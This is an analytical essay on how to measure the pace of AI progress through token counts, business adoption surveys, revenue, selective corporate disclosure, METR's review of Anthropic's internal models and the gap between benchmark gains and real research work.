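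Students use ChatGPT less during the holidays. Futurism cites a Rutgers University study of 10,000 prompts in which their use closely followed the academic calendar. The study covers only students, so it can't show what share of worldwide use comes from them. The best models' capabilities kept improving during the supposed collapse in use.

### Why token counts inflate

Token counts can also rise quickly without more people using AI or anyone getting more done. A language model keeps no memory between messages, so the software sends it the entire conversation again each time. Suppose someone asks five questions of 100 tokens each and the model answers each in 150 tokens. The model writes 750 tokens and reads 3,000, for a total of 3,750. If it answers in 400 tokens instead, it writes 2,000 and reads 5,500, for a total of 7,500, which is twice as many tokens for the same five questions.

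Those answer lengths are realistic, since Aubakirova and colleagues found that the average answer on OpenRouter grew from about 150 to 400 tokens in under two years. Much of the increase came from reasoning models, whose intermediate steps count as output. The average input grew from 1,500 tokens to over 6,000, mainly because programmers were sending large amounts of code.

Agents, which work through a task in many steps, inflate the token count further. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record and the model rereads the whole record every time, a 10-step task uses 55,000 input tokens and a 20-step task uses 210,000, nearly four times as many. The blogger minimaxir (2026) calculated that 98% of the tokens of one popular model on OpenRouter were input. Most companies now store the repeated text and charge about a tenth of the usual price for it, so a large rise in tokens may bring in little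 extra revenue.

Price changes also affect token counts. OpenAI discounted two of its GPT-5.6 models from 27 July to 14 August 2026. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use of Luna, the cheapest version, rose 13.8-fold during the offer, and use of the mid-range Terra rose 5.6-fold. Use of Sol, which was not discounted, rose by only a tenth. The models themselves did not change when the offer began. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that on 30 July OpenAI also announced list-price cuts of about 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra. At a fifth of the price, 13.8 times as many Luna tokens bring in only about 2.8 times as much revenue.

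Popularity is also a poor ranking of ability. In May 2026, Hy3 preview, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, was one of two that had overtaken Claude on OpenRouter by more than 50%. minimaxir tested it, found it well short of the best models, and guessed that a single large app accounted for most of its use. Codesota found that buyers on OpenRouter were choosing models more by price than by quality. In Codesota's data for spring 2026, Anthropic had 12% of the tokens but 46% of the spending.

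*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reports that OpenRouter's total rose from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. That is a nearly 14,000-fold increase, and no measure of ability grew as much in that time. Even a fivefold change in tokens can come from a discount, so it means little until someone has checked prices, request lengths and how many customers were responsible.

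### The Census survey of September 2025

Surveys avoid these problems by asking people directly. One of the largest is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to 1.2 million firms in rotating groups and produces new results every two weeks. From September 2023 it included a question on whether the firm had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services".

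In early September 2025, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the results by firm size. Apollo Academy's *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies* concluded that the data were starting to show a slowdown among firms with more than 250 employees, whose reported AI use had fallen from about 13.5% in June to about 12% at the end of August.

The coverage claimed more than the chart showed. Wilkins, in *Data Shows That AI Use Is Now Declining at Large Companies*, saw "signs of a major slowdown". Tom's Hardware's *AI adoption rate is declining among large companies* (2025) linked the figures to analysts' warnings of an "AI winter", a period when money and interest drain out of the field. ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption* was more careful and called the decline small and perhaps temporary. The coverage appeared weeks after the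 launch of GPT-5, when many people already believed AI had stalled.

Most of the 1.2 million firms in the survey don't reply, and few are large, so the survey's size is a weaker reason to trust the data than Tom's Hardware thought. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, counted about 20,000 responses per survey in late 2025, with 2.2% of them, or about 440, from firms with at least 250 employees. If the true rate were 12%, about 19 out of 20 samples of that size would give a figure between 9% and 15%. Voronoi, a site for data graphics, gives 9% for mid-August, when the smoothed line was near 12%.

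Each point on Apollo's chart is the average of the last six surveys, which reduces the error. Six surveys contain about 2,600 answers from large firms, so each average has a standard error of roughly 0.65 points, and the difference between two separate averages has a standard error of about 0.9. The fall of 1.5 points was about 1.6 standard errors, below the usual threshold of two. The true error could be smaller, since the same firms are surveyed again every 12 weeks, or larger, since the Census Bureau weights the answers. Measuring from the highest point on the chart also makes any later fall look bigger. The fall may have been real, but these data are not enough to establish that.

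Use among all firms was still rising, from about 5.7% to 9.6% on the old question in the year to September 2025, by Allen's figures. But firms with at least 250 employees make up under 1% of American firms and employ 56% of the workers, so a real decline in use among them would have mattered more than the overall rate suggested.

In November 2025, the Census Bureau changed the question to ask whether a firm used AI "in any of its business functions". The old wording seemed to exclude marketing, accounting and administration, where many firms use AI. In the European Union, only about 21% of the firms that use AI use it in production, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). Under the old question, an American firm that moved its AI tools from production to marketing would have appeared to stop using AI.

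| | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | About 10% in late 2025 | 17% at the change, 17 to 20% up to May 2026 |
| Firms with at least 250 employees | About 12% in August 2025 | 37% in spring 2026 |

Most of the jump in the first row happened overnight, when the wording changed, so it was not a sudden rush to adopt AI. A single line drawn through the second row would show large firms' use of AI tripling in under nine months. The 37% figure comes from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which covers December to May. The new wording was used throughout those months, and use rose among firms with at least 20 employees.

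No single multiplier can join the two series, because the new wording raised the reported rate by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. Applying the all-firm multiplier of 1.7 to large firms' 12% in August would give about 20% on the new wording, leaving 17 points of apparent growth by spring. Applying manufacturing's multiplier of 2.6 would give 31%, leaving only 6 points. A multiplier for large firms would have to come from the surveys just before and after the change, each of which has only a few hundred answers from those firms. The new series began after the summer dip, so it can't show whether the dip was real.

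Surveys also disagree because they count different things. Allen compares three from late 2025. The Census figure of 18% is the share of firms that use AI, 41% is the share of workers who use generative AI at work, and 78% is the share of workers whose employer uses AI in some way. In a hypothetical economy of ten firms, nine have 10 employees and one has 110. Only the large firm uses AI, and half its staff use it. Accurate surveys would then find that 10% of firms use AI, 28% of workers use it and 55% of workers are at a firm that uses it.

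None of the three would measure capability well even with a perfect sample. A firm counts once whether it uses a two-year-old chatbot for emails or this month's best model for most of its programming. The share also can't pass 100%, so adoption must eventually level off, as scores do on a saturated benchmark.

### Revenue

Paying for AI is stronger evidence of demand than answering a survey or using a free trial. Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. It also reflects how intensively people use AI, which web traffic and adoption surveys mostly don't measure. In August 2025, when the press was reporting that AI had hit a wall and large firms were supposedly retreating from it, OpenAI's annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12) was $13 billion. By mid-December it was $19 billion.

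This is evidence against the idea that demand for AI in general was weakening. It doesn't refute the Census dip, because Epoch AI estimates that consumer subscriptions provided at least 70% of OpenAI's revenue that summer.

Based on growth of about 4.3-fold a year, Epoch AI had expected OpenAI's annualised revenue to reach about $21 billion by the end of the year. Two weeks' growth at that pace adds about 6%, which covers more than half of the apparent 10% shortfall. Because annualised revenue is noisy, Epoch AI considers the two figures close enough to call the growth on trend.

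Revenue growth of 4.3-fold a year is about 13% a month. If it halved on a logarithmic scale, to 2.1-fold a year, revenue would be about 11% below the old trend after two months and 22% below after four. If any single figure may be off by 10%, the shortfall would be fairly clear after about four months, whereas a halving of growth in the ECI takes most of a year to show. But this result applies only to sales, and customers may keep adopting existing models long after the models stop improving.

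Revenue is no more reliable as a sign of acceleration. Todd found that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Gemini, was growing faster every year. Yet OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, and combined growth speeds up as the faster company becomes a larger part of the total, even if neither company's growth rate changes. For example, if one company starts with revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold every year, and the other starts with 10 and grows 10-fold, their combined revenue grows about 4.2-fold in the first year and 5.1-fold in the second.

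| | Slower company | Faster company | Total | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | 10 | 100 | |
| Year 1 | 315 | 100 | 415 | 4.2-fold |
| Year 2 | 1,103 | 1,000 | 2,103 | 5.1-fold |
| Year 3 | 3,859 | 10,000 | 13,859 | 6.6-fold |

Growth in the total accelerates even though neither company's growth does. Todd's test was whether Anthropic could keep up its pace after overtaking OpenAI, when it could no longer grow by taking OpenAI's customers.

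Annualising a short period exaggerates any change. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annualised growth rate of 81-fold (3⁴ = 81). Had it grown 2.7-fold, the annualised rate would have been 53-fold. Todd doubted that such growth could last, because Anthropic would run out of computing power to serve its customers. A shortage of chips can therefore hold revenue down while models improve and demand rises.

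A single model's revenue follows a different pattern from its company's total. Zhang and colleagues followed the models on OpenRouter from 2024 to 2026 and found that a leading model's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks of its launch period. The model doesn't change, but newer models from rival companies take about four fifths of the share it loses. Falling sales of a formerly leading model are therefore usually a sign of progress.

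In their account, a model loses share at a rate equal to buyers' sensitivity to capability times the speed at which rivals improve. If rivals improved half as fast, models would keep their share about twice as long, or about twenty-four weeks instead of twelve. Models keeping their share for longer could therefore be a sign of a plateau that doesn't depend on benchmark scores or market size. The sign would be rough, because OpenRouter's customers switch models more easily than most and the pace varies with the work. A leading model's share halves in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, and it doesn't decline in translation.

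## What companies publish and what they hold back

Traffic, surveys and revenue reflect only the models that customers can use. A company also has scores for unreleased models, records of the chips used to train each one, and results it chose not to publish. Selective disclosure distorts the apparent pace of progress only when the company becomes more or less selective. If every published score is two points too high, the trend line still rises at the right pace. If the excess grows from two points to six over a year, a true gain of 14 points looks like 18.

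### Benchmarks, rivals and private variants

A developer can test a new model on far more benchmarks than it reports at launch. Suppose it runs 20, the new model is no better than the old one on any of them, and chance moves each difference by about 3 percentage points. If the company publishes only the five best results, readers will see an average gain of about 3.6 points. The company can also choose which older model to compare against. GPT-5 scored 23.8 points higher than GPT-4 on the ECI but only 2.5 higher than o3-pro.

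Private testing adds another kind of selection. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, producing a ranking that companies like to advertise. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large companies could test many variants there in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. The entry that ranked second at the time was a version Meta had tuned for conversation. The version Meta released ranked 32nd when it was added. The Arena's operators replied that any developer could test as many models as it liked.

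Some of the benefit of private testing is luck. The best of 27 equally good variants will, on average, score about two standard errors too high. On an index with a standard error of 2 points, that adds 4 points, or more than three months of progress at the usual pace. New votes gradually remove this luck from an Arena score, but not the effect of tuning to voters' taste. A score that a company measures once and publishes is never corrected for luck. A company that had always tested 27 variants would still show the right pace of progress, but one that went from 5 variants to 27 within a year would add about 1.7 points, or six weeks of apparent progress, to that year's gain.

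### Missing compute figures

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it declined to say how much computing power it had used for training, citing competition and safety. Secrecy about training compute has since become common, so outsiders rely on estimates like Epoch AI's. Without the actual figure, outsiders can't tell whether a strong new model came from better methods or a bigger training run.

Epoch AI estimates from the Llama models that a fivefold increase in training compute adds about as much ability as half a year of progress. Claude Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of Anthropic's trend. A training run about five times larger than usual could explain that whole lead, and so could better methods with no extra compute. Anthropic credited advances by its human researchers. Publishing the ratio of the model's training compute to its predecessor's would have let outsiders judge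 whether that explanation was plausible.

### Models that stay inside the company

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers both released and unreleased models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) identifies two successors to Claude Mythos 5, called Model 1 and Model 2. Anthropic's staff were already using Model 2 heavily to write software and generate training data. The company rated it a noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 for much of its internal work, though a smaller improvement than Mythos Preview had been.

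If a company always releases its models three months after its staff start using them, outsiders underestimate how good the best models are but judge the pace of progress correctly. If the delay changes, they misjudge the pace too.

| Internal pace (points a year) | Delay at the start of the year | Delay at the end | Public gain over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 3 months | 3 months | 14 |
| 14 | None | 3 months | 10.5 |
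| 14 | 3 months | None | 17.5 |
| 28 | None | 6 months | 14 |

In the last row, the company doubles its pace and outsiders see no change. This is plausible because a company whose models are becoming dangerous faster has reason to hold them back for longer, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the most detailed outside look so far at one company's internal AI progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangements. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with Anthropic's data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. Anthropic could refuse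 individual requests, according to Brinsa, and METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models.

The central measurement used the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. It applies Epoch AI's method to Anthropic's own collection of benchmark scores, so it can include models that nobody outside the company has tested. Its scores are close to those on the public index but not interchangeable with them. OpenAI's o3, for example, scores 149 on the AECI and 147.1 on the public index. METR also recorded the day each model became available to most Anthropic employees, so models that never went on sale can be placed on the same timeline as the others.

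METR compared the pace since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, in the same spirit as the bent-line test.

| Analysis | Later pace divided by earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment, including evidence it could not publish | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it) |

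A ratio of 1.9 means that Anthropic gained nearly as much on benchmarks in one year as it had in the previous two. As Brinsa points out, the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 accounts for error in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most versions fit the data about equally well. At 1.1, Anthropic would be gaining about 1.5 extra points a year, less than the error in a single score. The published data are therefore better evidence that Anthropic sped up than that it doubled its pace. METR also noted that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which leaves fewer tests hard enough to measure the newest models.

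METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the speed-up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the comparison with other developers is misleading instead. Brinsa adds that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which would also make its later progress look faster.

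Anthropic may simply have been catching up. If, as nostalgebraist suspects, it got its boost from reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI, its trend would bend sharply in late 2025, while the industry's trend, which had already bent, would change much less. The break is visible in the ordinary ECI, even without internal models. Anthropic's unreleased models don't refute this explanation, because OpenAI's faster pace also lasted after 2024. METR also thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but it disagrees about what has kept the pace high since then.

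### What the unreleased models add

The released models alone are consistent with Mythos Preview having brought one jump while progress otherwise continued at the old pace. Mowshowitz was sceptical of this explanation but considers it a valid reading of the public models, though not once the internal models are included. Adding the most recent of these raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic safety document, to about 1.9.

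Later models matter so much because a one-time jump raises the average rate of progress less as time passes. Suppose progress normally runs at 14 points a year and one model adds 6 points on top of that, roughly the size of Mythos Preview's lead. Total progress, counted from just before the jump, is then 1.9 times normal after six months, 1.4 times after a year and 1.2 times after two years. If the rate of progress had doubled permanently, the ratio would stay at 2. METR's faster period had run for a full year, so a jump alone should have given a ratio of 1.4 or slightly more, which is below the bottom of METR's main interval.

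A jump followed by a steeper slope also fits. Two days after METR's chart came out, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI model redraw it in several ways. With a jump at Mythos Preview, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. When dprkay delayed the steeper slope by ten weeks, to give researchers time to use the new model, the ratio was 1.69. These versions suggest that the pace in much of 2026 was nearer one and a half times the old one and that part of the apparent doubling was the jump. dprkay guesses that the pace reached double the old one only recently, but allows that the pattern could be noise, given the size of the errors.

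The unreleased models also add less information than one would expect from their number. Two of them, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, each have the same date as a public model and differ from it by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the new pace. dprkay takes each pair to be versions of one underlying model. If so, a lucky training run would raise both scores, and each pair should count as little more than one measurement.

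### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this substantially uncertain. It was more confident that Anthropic's speedup did not come from faster growth in training compute, which only someone with the internal compute figures could check. dprkay points out that this check may rule out compute only as a cause of the steeper slope, so a bigger training run could still have caused the jump.

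The researchers METR interviewed gave different explanations. One said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. According to dprkay, one researcher's quoted answer was "My favored interpretation: [redacted non-AI factor]". Readers therefore know that at least one insider favored a non-AI explanation, but not what it was.

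The 80% figure affects whether Anthropic has crossed its safety threshold. If the old pace is 1, the new pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would now be progressing at 1.2 without AI, so AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7. The policy that took effect in July sets the threshold at double the pace the company would expect without AI's help. By this arithmetic, Anthropic would cross it only when its total pace reached about 2.7 times the old one, which is inside METR's range but above its central estimate. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, reads the policy as requiring a doubled pace for which automation is a plausible cause, and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her reading is simpler and doesn't depend on the 80% figure, which METR calls a guess.

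### Two versions of the August report

METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. It also wrote that it had not met its threshold, but was less confident of this than before.

According to Brinsa, the private version contained a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

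Anthropic's public statement was true, but a reader could not tell whether "not yet" meant 1.2 or 1.97. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is also tiny compared with the uncertainty. If METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is treated as a 90% interval around 1.97, the chance that the real figure was above 2 is about 48%. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was on the high side would lower that somewhat, but a reader of the public version would probably have put the chance much lower. Twelve weeks after the public report, METR's verdict came out that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

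### What METR could not show

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's November assessment, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. METR stated that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the main categories of redacted evidence as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Chan and Huamani report that METR found no shortage of computing power or data holding back Anthropic's progress. Readers cannot check this finding, which bears directly on whether the faster pace will last.

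Other redactions have mattered less. For METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, OpenAI had it remove details of a checklist, some long extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato, of METR, wrote that none of this affected the conclusions. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their terms were stricter and let Anthropic veto publication altogether, but it neither vetoed nor redacted anything. METR had far better access in November than the October reviewers had, but less of what it found became public.

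An earlier review by METR shows why access to the evidence matters. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, an error that a reader with only the published summary could not have found. METR also considered the survey too small to learn much from. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but mainly because of evidence that appeared later, including its own tests of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied heavily on non-public evidence, such as internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

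Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, he accepted that the redactions limited outside checking, but said the withheld details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up. His argument is strongest for the estimates of algorithmic progress, which could help a rival decide what to research, and weaker for a figure like the share of a speed-up that comes from hiring.

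Most of the evidence behind METR's conclusion is not public, but its judgment is still better evidence than a company's own statement. METR had no financial stake in the answer, and by Mowshowitz's account its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so the evidence must have been strong enough to change some minds. But METR wrote that most of the evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and its team was not unanimous. METR also depends on companies for access, and acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Partway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 deserves more attention than its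 headline figure of 2.

### Reasons to look fast and reasons to look slow

While METR worked on the assessment, Anthropic was preparing to go public in what Chan and Huamani say could be the largest stock listing ever. A company about to list benefits from looking fast, because investors pay for growth and researchers want to work where progress is happening. It also has reasons to look slow, because fast progress can bring regulation, trigger costly precautions under the company's own policy and show rivals what is possible. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, so evidence that his own company was speeding up both supported his warning and embarrassed him.

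Anthropic's statements varied with their audience. In August it said in a safety report that it had not met the threshold. In early November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" it, and on 10 November it told them that it had met it. Incentives could explain this pattern, but so could a real increase in pace over the autumn. Anthropic's published estimates were also rising, from at least 1.5 in a late-September safety document to about 1.7 in a later one. A false statement in a stock filing carries legal risk, which makes the filing harder to dismiss as advertising.

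A claim deserves more weight when making it goes against the company's interests. A disappointing score that a company publishes just before a share sale is good evidence of a disappointing model. Anthropic's declaration on 10 November is mixed evidence, because it impressed investors but also committed the company to expensive security work and outside reviews. Some companies also warn that their own flattering figures may mislead. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but added that this almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity.

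### What outsiders would need

METR's chart shows how little disclosure it takes. It contained a few dates and scores for unreleased models, and within two days an anonymous commenter had used them to test explanations that METR had not put forward. Several other disclosures would help without giving away much about how a company trains its models:

- The date on which most staff could use each model, and its scores, published after a delay. These would show outsiders whether the gap between the internal and public frontiers was growing.
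- Scores on a fixed list of benchmarks, model by model, with the number of variants tested. Statisticians could then see whether the analyses that gave 1.1 fit worse than those that gave 2.9.
- Each model's training compute as a multiple of its predecessor's, which would help separate bigger runs from better methods.
- Old forecasts. METR saw Anthropic's predictions for a future model, and once that model is out, publishing them would show whether insiders had expected the result.

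If evidence really is too sensitive to publish, a second evaluator could examine it independently. Mowshowitz goes further and suggests that Congress obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

Publishing scores late protects a company's secrets but makes the scores less useful as a warning. At Anthropic's recent pace of about 29 points a year, a six-month-old score is more than 14 points behind the company's internal frontier, so a rival would learn little from it. But even without a delay, a doubling of the pace takes about half a year to show in monthly scores, so with a six-month delay outsiders wouldn't know until about a year after it began.

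## Whether gains on checkable tasks show up in real work

Even if companies published every benchmark score immediately, outsiders would still have to work out what the scores represent. Most of the tasks behind the ECI and METR's time horizons have answers that software can check, but much paid work doesn't. A trend line can therefore be real and still overstate how fast AI is improving in general. Figures from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that the overstatement is large, at least for AI research.

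### Why checkable tasks improve fastest

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks each attempt, and training makes the steps that led to success more likely. Programming suits this method because a computer can run the same tests thousands of times at almost no cost. Mathematics also suits it when a problem has a known answer or a proof that software can verify. Newsroom America notes that the method is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as when a researcher picks a new direction.

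An unreliable judge can reward wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose a model gets a task right in 10% of its attempts. A perfect checker would reward only those attempts. A judge who approves 90% of the good answers and 20% of the bad ones would, out of 100 attempts, reward 9 good answers and 18 bad ones, so two thirds of the rewards would go to wrong answers. That share is even higher on harder tasks, where fewer attempts are right.

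Benchmark builders prefer checkable tasks because they are easy to score and the results are hard to dispute. Models also train most effectively on these tasks, so benchmarks most often test the skills that training improves most.

How much gains on checkable tasks speed up a whole job depends on the rest of the job. If checkable work takes half the hours and AI makes that half twice as fast, the whole job gets 1.33 times faster. If AI makes that half ten times as fast, the job gets 1.82 times faster, and at a hundred times as fast, 1.98. The step from ten to a hundred would look like enormous progress on a benchmark, but someone doing the job would hardly notice it.

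The evidence that checkability separates strong areas from weak ones is suggestive but incomplete. The benchmark WeirdML, whose unusual conditions companies have probably not trained for, showed no speed-up when the others did. But checkability can't explain all of the difference. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between 1 August and 18 October, agents at OpenAI succeeded without human help on 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but on only 25% of jobs that involved writing code to run and serve models, even though software can test much of that code. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR’s time horizon* examines transcripts of METR's tests to find what makes agents so much stronger on some tasks than on others, and finds little support for any of the hypotheses. It attributes this mostly to the data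 and the method, so it is weak evidence either way.

### METR's tasks that need judgment

METR added tasks without an answer key to the tests it published in November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks relevant to automating AI research, and Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models had to score philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

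Both tasks test skills that research depends on. Designing an evaluation requires deciding what is worth measuring, and scoring an argument requires telling good reasoning from bad when nobody can run a test. The same models were doing far better on METR's coding tasks, where the time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

These results show a current gap, but they can't yet show whether it is growing or shrinking. If no evaluation counts as useful, the score is zero, and the next generation of models could be much better and still score zero. The raters were METR staff, who have high standards for evaluations and know the subject better than almost anyone. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the move to more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended ones, but said much more work was needed.

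### Naam's argument

On 21 November, the day after METR's post, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimated the size of the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). In September, he had argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop by which AI improves AI would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The November essay is about the evidence many people cite for such a loop.

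He converts a model's ECI score into the time horizon that METR would be expected to find at an 80% success rate (the 80% horizon is shorter than the usual 50% one). He then compares this with the 80% horizon implied by data on real work inside the company that built the model. For OpenAI, the data come from a post about its own researchers' use of agents, and for Google, from the model card for Gemini 4.

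| Source of the estimate | Times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon | Times longer than Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| ECI scores of the matching models | 33 | 41 |
| Best ECI score on 1 September | 133 | 177 |
| *AI 2027* | 111 | 114 |

The best ECI score on 1 September corresponds to a time horizon of 26.7 hours. Dividing that by 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google gives internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. If the ratio of 33 is based on the same 12 minutes, OpenAI's models should have managed tasks of about six and a half hours.

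Naam also claims that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either the scenario or the ECI-based estimates predict. He thinks the gap exists because people test AI on tasks with a clear success or failure, which leaves out the messiness of real work, even in computer science. He doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith, and he credits METR with trying to fix its benchmarks.

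### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from September, explains how the company measures agents' success on researchers' tasks. An AI classifier reads researchers' sessions with agents and decides whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time they would have taken a person and leaves out sessions where the outcome was unclear. In November, OpenAI published a follow-up post with an updated method.

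EconoTimes reports the new figures for two groups of tasks. The calculation below converts these figures into time horizons using METR's formula, which relates the time a task takes a human to an AI's chance of completing it. It treats the groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric means of their lower and upper bounds.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success without help, tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
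| Success without help, tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply, so his figure looks about right for this kind of data. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months, while METR's pace would have given 3.9-fold growth. The 80% horizon hardly moved.

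That last result is fragile, though, because the curve is determined by only two points, and the 80% horizon is a tenth as long as the shorter of them. If October's figure for the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes, more than double March's, while the 50% horizon would have changed by only about 8 minutes. So there is decent evidence that AI is improving more slowly on real work than on benchmarks, but much thinner evidence that its ability to do real work reliably is barely improving. Data on tasks of under two hours would settle whether that ability is improving.

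OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. That could hide progress. Suppose that in March agents succeed on 60% of routine tasks and 10% of open-ended ones, and that 20% of the tasks are open-ended. The overall rate is 50%. By October the agents succeed on 75% and 25%, but half the tasks are now open-ended because researchers trust them with more. The overall rate is still 50%, although agents improved at both kinds of task. The September post has some evidence that this happened, since researchers delegated higher-level and longer tasks more often as the year went on.

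### Three objections to Naam

Naam lists three objections of unequal strength to his argument: the ECI might not be the ideal measure, Anthropic might be far ahead, and some of the real tasks might be impossible.

Part of the gap could come from the conversion. ECI scores predict METR's time horizons well but not perfectly, and ErnestScribbler found that errors in the human timings could shift all of METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3. If that full error had inflated the gap, correcting it would reduce the ratio of 33 to 14. Counting failed human attempts makes METR's horizons longer, which widens the gap. The 26.7-hour figure, and the ratios of 133 and 177 that depend on it, are less certain because METR considered its old suite unreliable above 16 hours.

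Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. If that also holds for OpenAI's tasks, a model with OpenAI's 12-minute horizon is nearly as able as one with a 30-minute horizon, and the gap measured from 30 minutes is about 13-fold. But this weakens the optimists' case on growth, because a horizon should rise quickly through that range even if ability improves only a little.

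None of these corrections closes the gap, but what remains is not very surprising, because time horizons vary greatly with the kind of work. They are 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen than on software tasks, partly because models interpret images poorly. The objection that the ECI is the wrong measure is therefore close to Naam's own position that a horizon measured on one set of tasks is weak evidence about the horizon on another.

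The objection about Anthropic doesn't affect the ratios of 33 and 41, since each compares a company's data with its own models' scores. It could still matter for the wider question, because Anthropic's internal agents might be doing much better than OpenAI's. A 33-fold lead on horizons would take five doublings, or about a year and a half at METR's pace. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's best released model was within a point and a half of Anthropic's on the ECI, a gap of less than two months' progress. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's internal agents, because the company redacted most of METR's key evidence.

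The objection about impossible tasks is the best of the three. METR picks tasks that have a solution. A researcher at work may ask for something that can't be done, or that needs a password the agent doesn't have, or may drop the idea halfway. If a share u of the tasks is impossible, METR's curve becomes

p = (1 − u) · σ(a − b · log₂(t))

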